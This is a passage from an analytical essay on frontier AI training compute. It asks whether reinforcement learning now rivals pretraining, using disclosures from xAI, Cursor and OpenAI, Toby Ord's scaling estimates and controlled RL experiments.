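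The same RL run is thus five times as large as pretraining and fine-tuning if the base model's compute is excluded, but less than a hundredth of pretraining if it is included. Cursor did include the base model in its comparisons. A reader who sees a figure like 1,697 against 327 without this explanation could easily conclude that RL now uses far more compute than pretraining.

### Which cases show parity

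| Model and date | What the developer disclosed | RL compared with | Unit | Parity with pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL compute ten times Grok 3's, as The Information reports | RL for an earlier model | Not stated | Cannot be told from this figure |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Launch slide with RL about level with pretraining | xAI's own pretraining, at frontier scale | Unclear, probably chip time | Plausible in chip time, unlikely in FLOP |
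| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training above pretraining | Pretraining of an unnamed base | Not stated | Yes, on Cursor's word |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | A quarter of all compute from the base | Moonshot's pretraining | Not stated | Probable, if extra pretraining was modest |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% for extra training and RL | Moonshot's pretraining | Not stated | Fairly safe, with the same condition |
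| CantoneseLLM v2, September 2026 | 1,697 GPU-hours against 327 | The project's own other training | GPU-hours | No, once the base counts |

RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute in models built on an open base model that took fairly little compute to pretrain. At frontier scale, the only evidence in the table that it has caught up is one ambiguous slide. The slide makes it somewhat more likely than not that Grok 4's RL and pretraining used equal chip time, mainly because xAI had enough chips and the tenfold claim fits. For the two to use equal FLOP, RL would have to use chips as efficiently as pretraining does or take much more chip time than the slide suggests.

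Chip time is a better measure than operations of what developers believe, because a developer short of chips gives up GPU-hours when it chooses RL, whether or not the arithmetic units are busy. If the slide is accurate, xAI was willing to use as many GPU-hours on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining, though the RL hours yielded perhaps a fifth to two-fifths as many operations. That would be a strong sign of confidence in RL in 2025, but it wouldn't show whether the decision was right.

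FLOP is a better unit than GPU-hours for comparing the size of training runs across years, and the gap between the two measures should narrow as chips change. Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems have about 13 terabytes of shared fast memory, compared with roughly one terabyte in the eight-chip servers that xAI had for Grok 4, so a very large model fits inside one rack with room for long rollouts. The same GPU-hours of RL would then yield more FLOP, and a developer could report a jump in RL compute, measured in FLOP, without moving any chips from pretraining.

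The tenfold growth in RL compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4 is hard to repeat. Another tenfold increase in chip time at the same efficiency would need about 2.2 billion GPU-hours. That is 15 months on the cluster that trained Grok 4, or three months on the million H100-equivalents that Cursor attributes to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. SpaceXAI could do it on the newer cluster, but only by using every chip there for RL on one model, which would leave none for pretraining.

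## Did developers move away from pretraining, and have they returned to it?

Two OpenAI models did more than any others to suggest that the driver of progress had changed. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it had trained with a very large pretraining run. Six months later it released GPT-5, which was better at tasks such as coding and search, although OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT generation had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, twice Epoch AI's figure for all of Grok 4's training.

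Many people had already lost faith in larger pretraining runs because GPT-4.5 disappointed them. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI would train GPT-5 on less compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which counts only the final training run, offers an explanation for the drop that does not require pretraining to have failed. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Researchers then developed the RL methods behind reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

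In an illustration by Epoch AI, pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million and post-training cost $2 million. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. If the gains were equal, each extra dollar would bring about 100 times as much improvement in post-training, because so little had been spent there.

The new methods also made the existing post-training budget more productive. Epoch AI thinks $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match GPT-4.5 at about a tenth of the cost. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures are illustrative, since Epoch AI's own central estimate of GPT-4.5's cost was nearer $390 million.

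This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it would choose to spend less. A company with $202 million and two equally effective uses for it would do best to put about $101 million into each, and the result should be far better than a $22 million model.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could not yet spend that much on RL productively. New RL methods need a lot of testing, which takes more time and compute on a larger model because the model has to generate every attempt at a task. RL also needs tasks that a program or an expert can grade. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article in the chip and AI newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how hard these tasks are to collect. One pipeline started with 450,000 code changes from public software projects and produced 21,336 usable programming tasks.

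OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A larger pretraining run would have taken months, followed by post-training. Epoch AI therefore believes OpenAI did as much RL as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which must have mattered to OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of free users. Epoch AI is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one. But distillation would not have saved time, since the large model would have had to be trained first. Serving costs and the rush to release a model both favoured a small one, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

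Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The compute used for final training runs fell, but those runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers were able to increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI concluded that this growth could not last much more than a year, after which better models would again need larger training runs. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

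OpenAI's RL compute had probably already grown more slowly than tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of RL compute in September 2024 would have become $200 million by May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out. RL alone would then have cost as much as Epoch AI's illustrative figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which doesn't fit with GPT-5 having used less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

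### One base model, several releases

Kourabi and Patel make the stronger claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the base model of GPT-4o, released in 2024, and that post-training and more RL compute alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. If so, OpenAI needed no new pretraining for GPT-5, which fits Epoch AI's argument about time.

They do not give a source for the shared base, and the claim supports a view they already held, since their newsletter had argued in June 2025 that scaling RL was the critical path to better models. Other accounts agree with parts of the claim, though they may draw on the same rumours. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post that estimates model sizes from the memory of AI chips, says that o3 and GPT-5.1 probably came from the same pretraining run as GPT-4o. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained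 base model since GPT-4.5* implies that none of the GPT-5 models before GPT-5.5 had a completely new base.

When a developer builds several releases on one base model, it is hard to say how much of each release's training compute was pretraining. Suppose a base model takes 90 units of compute to pretrain, and three releases built on it use 10, 30 and 50 units of RL. The table shows four ways to calculate the split between pretraining and RL.

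| What is counted | Pretraining | RL | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third release, new compute only | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Third release, with a third of the base | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Third release, with the whole base | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| All three releases together | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Counting only new compute would make it look as though the developer had abandoned pretraining. Dividing the base's compute among the releases is fairer, but it still understates pretraining for the later ones, which use more RL. Counting the whole base toward every release overstates pretraining, because the three releases would add up to 270 units when the developer used 90.

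If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI's base model did not change from o1 to GPT-5, then RL and other post-training drove its progress over that period. This doesn't show how much a better base model would have added, because OpenAI didn't release one with a full course of RL in that time.

Kourabi and Patel write that other developers, especially Google but also Anthropic and xAI, gained a lot from scaling up pretraining. They estimate that when Gemini 2.5 Pro launched, Google had probably used less than 5% as much compute to post-train it as to pretrain it, and that the share was higher for Gemini 3 but still small compared with other developers' shares. They put the post-training share for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. xAI scaled up pretraining for Grok 3 and then seems to have reused that run for Grok 4.

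These are also outside estimates. If they are roughly right, OpenAI accounted for most of the move away from pretraining in 2025, while Google stayed near the frontier with a very different split of compute. A forecaster who generalised from OpenAI would have misjudged what was driving progress at Google.

### New base models in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The Next Web described it as the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which fits Kourabi and Patel's January statement that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems.

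A new base model isn't necessarily larger than the last one. GPT-5.5 generates each token as quickly as GPT-5.4, so the two models could be similar in size. But GPT-5.5 could also be much larger, because speed depends on the chips too, and a mixture-of-experts model can have many more total weights without much more work per token.

Elon Musk has been the most open about new pretraining. In a post collected by the site Backlist, he announced that V9-Medium, a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion weights, had finished training. He said its supplementary training included a lot of Cursor's data and that RL would begin in a few days. This matches Cursor's account of Grok 4.5, so V9-Medium is probably Grok 4.5's base model.

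The blogger alby13 (2026) relayed in April that seven models were in training at Colossus 2. The largest would reportedly have 10 trillion weights, 20 times as many as Grok 4.20, the current model at the time, and take about two months to pretrain. Musk's statement that Grok 4 had 100 times the training of Grok 2 was almost certainly wrong, so this plan is weak evidence of what SpaceXAI eventually trained.

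There are only guesses about the size of Anthropic's Mythos models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum page, estimates model sizes from the hardware Anthropic probably had in mind for each, assuming that Anthropic makes its models about as large as the hardware allows. Opus 4 might have 3 trillion weights, which would fit in the 6 terabytes of fast memory in a rack of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Mythos might have 10 trillion, because Google's newer chips can hold a much larger model.

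GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, matters most for Epoch AI's forecast. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The accompanying system card describes alignment improvements that begin with the composition of the pretraining data, so at least some of the pretraining was new.

Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.5 came out that month, so GPT-5.5's original pretraining can hardly have included all the same text. OpenAI could have pretrained Astra from scratch or continued pretraining an existing base on newer text. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run, and Brockman replied that OpenAI was not discussing the model's internal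 details.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, and that it had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause. A large new pretraining run would hardly fit into that time, so GPT-6.2 probably uses an existing base model. If so, counting only its new compute would again make pretraining look unimportant.

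### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI describes Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). "Largest" could refer to the number of chips instead of total compute, but a rough calculation suggests that total compute was also larger than in its earlier runs.

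Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply between 3.6 million and 16.5 million H100-days of compute. Astra used a newer generation of chips, Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, according to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. Astra's run would have passed the low estimate for GPT-4.5 after 14 days and the high one after 66.

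OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. Sam Altman said on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at Abilene, the Stargate site in Texas. *GPT 6*, an online tracker, identifies that model as GPT-6. If so, the run may have begun almost six months before the release. He could also have meant GPT-5.5, which came out six weeks after he spoke.

The comparison is less certain in FLOP, because RL performs fewer operations per chip. If half of Astra's chip time went to RL, and RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, the run would have needed 110 days to pass the high estimate for GPT-4.5, which is still possible. Epoch AI's forecast was therefore probably right, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

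No estimate of Astra's total training compute seems to exist. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and notes that developers often keep secret exactly how much compute they use.

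Nesov's forum post does give a figure for a leading 2026 model, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thinks probably describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. He arrives at it roughly like this:

1. Current racks can serve a model with about 10 trillion weights at a reasonable speed.
2. About one weight in eight is active for any given token, which makes 1.3 trillion active weights.
3. His other figures imply about 120 training tokens per active weight, or 156 trillion tokens.
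4. The standard formula, 6 × active weights × training tokens, then gives 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The number of tokens rises with the size of the model, so compute rises with the square of the size. If Mythos 5 had half as many active weights, the same calculation would give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4's. The estimate is a reasonable guess about what the hardware allows, but it isn't based on information from Anthropic.

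Even at Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest runs would have grown more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost twice Nesov's figure.

Epoch AI's forecast was about total training compute, and it allowed that the growth could come from either pretraining or RL. A larger run for Astra therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has returned to pretraining. The evidence for that is the new base model for GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's mention of pretraining among its bets for Astra. Brockman also said that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, but gave no figure, so some of the extra compute may not have gone into making the model more capable.

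### Had pretraining stopped paying, or had OpenAI postponed it?

The largest models were not the best ones, which is the best evidence that scaling up pretraining was no longer worthwhile. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If they had kept pace with the largest runs, which grew about fivefold a year, they would have used more than 50 times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat the best models from competing developers.

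GPT-4.5 and Behemoth are a poor test of whether returns to pretraining have fallen, though, because people compared them with smaller models that had much more RL. A large base model with little RL can lose to a small one with a lot of RL even if pretraining helps as much as ever. A fair test would give both the same RL. OpenAI may have done this internally, but it has not published such a comparison.

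Hardware gave OpenAI a good reason to wait, because RL runs slowly on a model that has to be split across several groups of closely linked chips. Nesov calculates that at roughly 80 tokens a second, the servers of 2023 and 2024 could handle models with up to about 1.3 trillion weights. Two of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which arrived in 2025, have about 28 terabytes of fast memory. If half of that memory holds weights at 4 bits each, the two racks could handle a model with about 27 trillion weights.

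OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size. If the model had several trillion weights, as a run of that scale would suggest, OpenAI could have pretrained it in 2024 but could not have run RL on it efficiently until it had enough of the new racks. It then trained Astra on that type of rack. The hardware explanation also fits the difference between OpenAI and Google. Google designs its own chips and links thousands of them together, so it was less limited by the memory of an eight-chip server, and it kept scaling up pretraining.

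OpenAI may also have had trouble with its pretraining runs. Kourabi and Patel write that it has fixed its pretraining problems, but they do not describe them. If a technical fault held back GPT-4.5, its reception is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

Postponement is the better explanation. OpenAI trained a new base model once it had the hardware and more experience with RL, and the other leading developers seem never to have stopped training new ones. But the explanation is easy to fit to any result, because a supporter can always blame a disappointing base model on too little RL. A model with a much larger base and the same RL as its predecessor would provide stronger evidence, but no developer has released one with enough detail to check.

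Benchmark gains by the 2026 models don't show how much pretraining contributed, because developers changed the base model, the RL, the data and the chips together. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, against 37.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Astra scored 74.1% against Sol's 72.7%.

OpenAI may also have wanted a new base model mainly because RL works better on a stronger one. Even a developer that expected most of its gains to come from RL would have had reason to invest in better pretraining.

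## How much capability does extra compute for reinforcement learning or inference buy?

A developer that moves compute into RL expects its models to improve, but developers have been wrong before. To judge the result, an outsider needs to know how much the models improved and how much compute that took. Early RL used very little compute, so almost any improvement looked large relative to the compute used.

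The table shows how the cost of ten times more RL depends on the starting point, with pretraining as 1 unit.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

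RL compute can grow much faster than the total training budget only for a short time. Suppose RL starts at 5% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the budget for a final training run grows fourfold a year. RL alone would use the whole budget in under seven months. After that it could grow only as fast as the budget, and a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

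### When Epoch AI expected RL growth to slow

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated how close developers were to this limit. Its evidence for how fast they were approaching it was an OpenAI chart in which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI takes the chart to count only RL compute, because it shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little training in total would hardly solve any of the problems.

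There was less evidence on the size of RL runs. Epoch AI estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the compute for pretraining its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with RL but without worked examples. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 H800 chip-hours, enough for at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's estimate therefore looks too high, unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero.

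Even the higher estimate is only about $1 million, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used even less RL compute, about 10²³ FLOP, or under 1% of what was used to pretrain its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 0.01%. Both did well on benchmarks, but Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore got some of the benefit of other developers' RL, so their own RL compute is weak evidence of how much is needed to advance the frontier.

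Epoch AI concluded that RL for o1 and o3 still used less compute than the largest training runs, which used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that the gap was probably not many factors of ten. If the gap was less than a thousandfold, tenfold growth every few months would close it in about a year. RL compute would then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. TechRepublic's headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025), replaced "might" with "will".

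Epoch AI was more cautious about capability than about compute. Developers could run short of suitable problems, and RL might not carry over to work that is hard to grade. But better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case improvement could continue after compute growth slowed. By April 2026, a report summarised on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* had found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. This shows that reasoning training improved capability while it used relatively little compute, but it is weaker evidence of the gains to expect as that compute grows.

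### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to measure how much extra compute improves capability by reading the slopes off charts that OpenAI had published at its model launches. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed one graph of AIME scores against RL compute and another against test-time compute. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor. OpenAI had removed the numbers, but a later version confirmed that each axis covered about a hundredfold increase. At the launch of o3, OpenAI published a longer graph that covered the RL training of both models.

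| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, test-time compute | 100 times | About 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | About 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | About 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

On a logarithmic axis, performance rises about half as steeply with RL compute as with test-time compute. Ord therefore estimates that the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute, so moving from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more test-time compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. His own readings of the two RL charts give about 4,000 and 7,000 times, which he rounds up to 10,000. The difference is small on a logarithmic axis but matters when he builds on the estimate.

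Comparisons between finished models agree with the slopes. OpenAI's charts show that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 was trained with ten times as much RL compute. This fits Ord's rule, under which ten times as much RL compute should match the effect of about three times as much inference compute. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and on the GPQA science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but it doesn't confirm the rule because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used for GPT-5.

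Ord then estimates how much extra RL compute would match the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations. He takes from two earlier studies, one by Villalobos and Atkinson, that 1,000 times more test-time compute matches 100 times more training compute. Since RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, matching a GPT generation through RL alone would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

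This last figure is sensitive to two uncertain exchange rates, which are multiplied together in the exponent. With the slope from o1's RL chart, and everything else the same, it is about 290,000. With MIRI's exchange rate from its GPQA comparison, 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute, it falls to about 60,000. A developer that had already raised RL compute to the level of pretraining could not increase it by any of these factors, which is Ord's main point. He calculates that to raise training compute a millionfold, xAI would have to replace every GPU in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

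He also explains why extra RL had been worth the compute up to that point. If ten times more RL took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, OpenAI used about 9% more compute to train a model that needed a third of the tokens. He expected another tenfold or hundredfold increase in RL to bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability", after which RL would no longer bring gains for so little extra compute.

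A large increase in RL compute can reduce a developer's total compute use if the model serves enough users. Suppose a developer has used 1 unit of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL, and uses 20 units to serve the model. Serving then takes ten times as much compute as training, a ratio OpenAI may have reached in 2025. Ten times more RL takes 9 extra units. If the new model needs a third of the tokens for the same quality, serving falls from 20 units to 6.7, a saving of 13.3. A second tenfold increase takes 90 more units and saves only about 4.4. On Ord's numbers, a widely used model therefore justifies one tenfold increase in RL beyond parity with pretraining but not two, which is close to his own forecast.

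### Where the estimate is weak

One commenter on *How well does RL scale* (2025) objected that Ord had looked only at the steep part of the curve, where extra test-time compute still helps. Longer reasoning eventually stops helping, and the commenter argued that the purpose of RL is to raise the level at which this happens. A version of Grok 4 without RL would presumably not match the released model, even with 100 times more inference.

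Ord largely accepted this. He replied that most of RL's benefit comes from enabling longer reasoning, so a developer spends compute on RL during training and then spends more on the longer answers. He also admitted that his warning about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence sounded stronger than he intended. In the October version of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord wrote that "we may have lost" that ability. He changed this to "we may be losing" it in the November version.

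Ord's exchange rate applies to models that already have a good deal of RL. It cannot be used to estimate what 100 times more inference would do for a base model, and would probably overstate the gain badly.

Bounded benchmarks are a further difficulty, since an AIME score can't pass 100%. Ord assumes that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-shaped curve, where the gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on where the model starts. A model near the ceiling gains little on the benchmark, even if extra training has made it much better at harder problems that the benchmark leaves out. Both of OpenAI's o1 graphs use the same benchmark, so the ceiling affects both slopes, but not necessarily equally.

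A commenter called Peter pointed out that xAI's slide showing RL compute equal to pretraining compute had no numbers, and doubted that anyone could conclude much from it. Another, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that a millionfold increase in RL compute would be impossible if RL was already near that level. That is right about the millionfold figure, but the ratio still matters for the next tenfold increase, which would take much less compute if RL is still at 10% of pretraining than if the two are equal. Peter later added that comparisons of successive models, such as o3 and GPT-5, mix the effects of RL with other changes.

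Ord linked RL's poor returns to how little a model learns from a rollout. A long answer may earn only one bit of feedback, right or wrong, while in pretraining the model gets a correction at every token. A commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob objected that if RL were 10,000 times less informative throughout training, its curve would shift to the right but keep the same slope. For the slope to be lower, RL would have to become less informative as training goes on.

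They agreed on one way this could happen. DeepSeek's report on R1 shows answers growing in length from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, an almost steady rise. The calculation that follows is short:

1. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, n, the compute for all steps together grows as n².
2. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore pays for only ten times more steps.
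3. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

Longer answers alone could thus halve RL's slope. Developers could recover some of the loss by keeping answers short, but they would lose some of the long reasoning that makes RL useful. Jacob expected RL to do better than Ord's estimate once developers improved their data as well as adding compute. He guessed that matching the gain from a given multiple of pretraining compute would take that multiple of RL compute raised to the power of 1.5 to 2, rather than Ord's 3.

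| Power | RL increase that matches 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (Jacob, low) | 1,000 times |
| 2 (Jacob, high) | 10,000 times |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times |

Jacob's figures are also guesses, but if a GPT-sized step takes 1,000 times as much compute, a developer could get part of the way there over several years of normal growth in compute.

Another commenter argued that developers also have reason to keep adding RL because models can learn some skills only by practising tasks, not from ordinary text. Even if spending 5% of compute on RL were best for skills that pretraining can also teach, a developer might spend 70% on RL to get the skills that pretraining can't. Under that view, comparing RL and pretraining on one benchmark misses most of RL's value.

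### What controlled experiments found

OpenAI's charts cover a few models with secret training methods. Researchers have since run experiments in which they vary RL compute and keep the rest fixed. Khatri and colleagues ran the largest early set, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that practised mathematics problems. They fitted this curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

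Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model gets 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first two of these tenfold increases each add 41% of the possible gain, and the third adds 8%.

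Khatri and colleagues then tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending it to 100,000. The actual results followed it closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. These forecasts cover a two- to threefold increase in compute, while Ord's chain of estimates covers a factor of a million. The longest run also used only about a thousandth of the chip time that the forum estimate gives for Grok 4's RL, even after allowing for the run's faster chips.

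In these experiments, the ceiling depended on the RL method, which supports the objection that Ord measured only one generation of RL. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems, a gain that extra compute alone could not have produced. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer that relied on small tests could choose a method that does worse in long runs. Other changes, such as cutting the time chips spend waiting, mostly let the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

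Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this curve with a simpler one without a ceiling, in which the score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. They trained the 14-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in one run on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two curves were almost identical up to step 200. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. An outsider who sees only the first part of such a run can't tell whether it will level off.

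Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. Scores on coding and planning tests departed further from the fitted curves, and some fell. Earlier work, including by Khatri and colleagues, had made predictions for held-out problems of the kind the model practised on. A law fitted to mathematics scores may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the general work that customers pay for. Evidence from commercial developers is scarce, but Meta has reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose by a steady amount each time the number of RL steps was multiplied by the same factor, according to Cheng and colleagues.

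The returns to compute look different when researchers use a measure that has no maximum. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents with Elo, a system from chess, by counting how often one agent outscored another on the same set of levels. Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means that an agent with ten times the compute of another wins about four games in five. The relation held for runs with up to 100 times the compute of those used for fitting, though the average game score was hard to predict.

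These agents were not language models and had no pretraining, so the numbers don't apply to language models. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that such laws exist for every kind of task. In Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They link this to a known problem in which learning one skill delays an agent's learning of another.

Capability can also be measured by the difficulty of the problems a model can solve. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used artificial logic puzzles whose proofs could be made longer or richer. The RL compute needed to learn proofs of depth D grew as a power of D, with an exponent ranging from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Ten times more RL compute would allow proofs about nine times as deep in the simplest case and 2.4 times as deep in the richest. Measured by depth, the return on RL compute is much better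 than the gains on AIME suggest, though it still depends heavily on the kind of problem.

Across the experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute gives a steady gain over some range, and the size of the gain depends on the base model, the method and the test. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, as the chess experiments would suggest. Ord's slopes come from models that probably shared one base, so they would not include any gain from using a larger one.

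### Test-time compute as a driver

Serving compute is the number of users a model has, times the number of questions each one asks, times the compute used per answer. Growth in the first two shows that the model is popular, but only the third can make an answer better. When it does, test-time compute is itself a driver of capability, because the same weights score higher with more compute.

Suppose two developers each use twelve times as much serving compute as a year ago, so their accounts show the same growth in serving. One has twelve times as many users, while the other has twice as many users and uses six times as much compute per answer. At Ord's slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, the second developer's extra compute per answer would be worth about 23 points on a benchmark like AIME.

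An outsider can tell these cases apart by testing one model at several reasoning lengths. Ord found the same slope as OpenAI's in results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On some tests, though, scores level off below 80%.

A model can also use test-time compute by making many separate attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1%, the model will almost always fail on its first attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the model favour its usual strategies and p falls to 0.01%, that chance drops to 10%, while the first-attempt score hardly changes.

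Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised their models' first-attempt scores in mathematics but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the Qwen model also used fewer distinct approaches per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model seldom solved, RL raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. More RL can therefore either increase or reduce the benefit of extra attempts, while it generally makes longer reasoning more useful.

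Because RL and longer reasoning depend on each other, there is often no single answer to how much each contributed. A hypothetical model illustrates the problem:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 32% |
| After RL | 38% | 65% |

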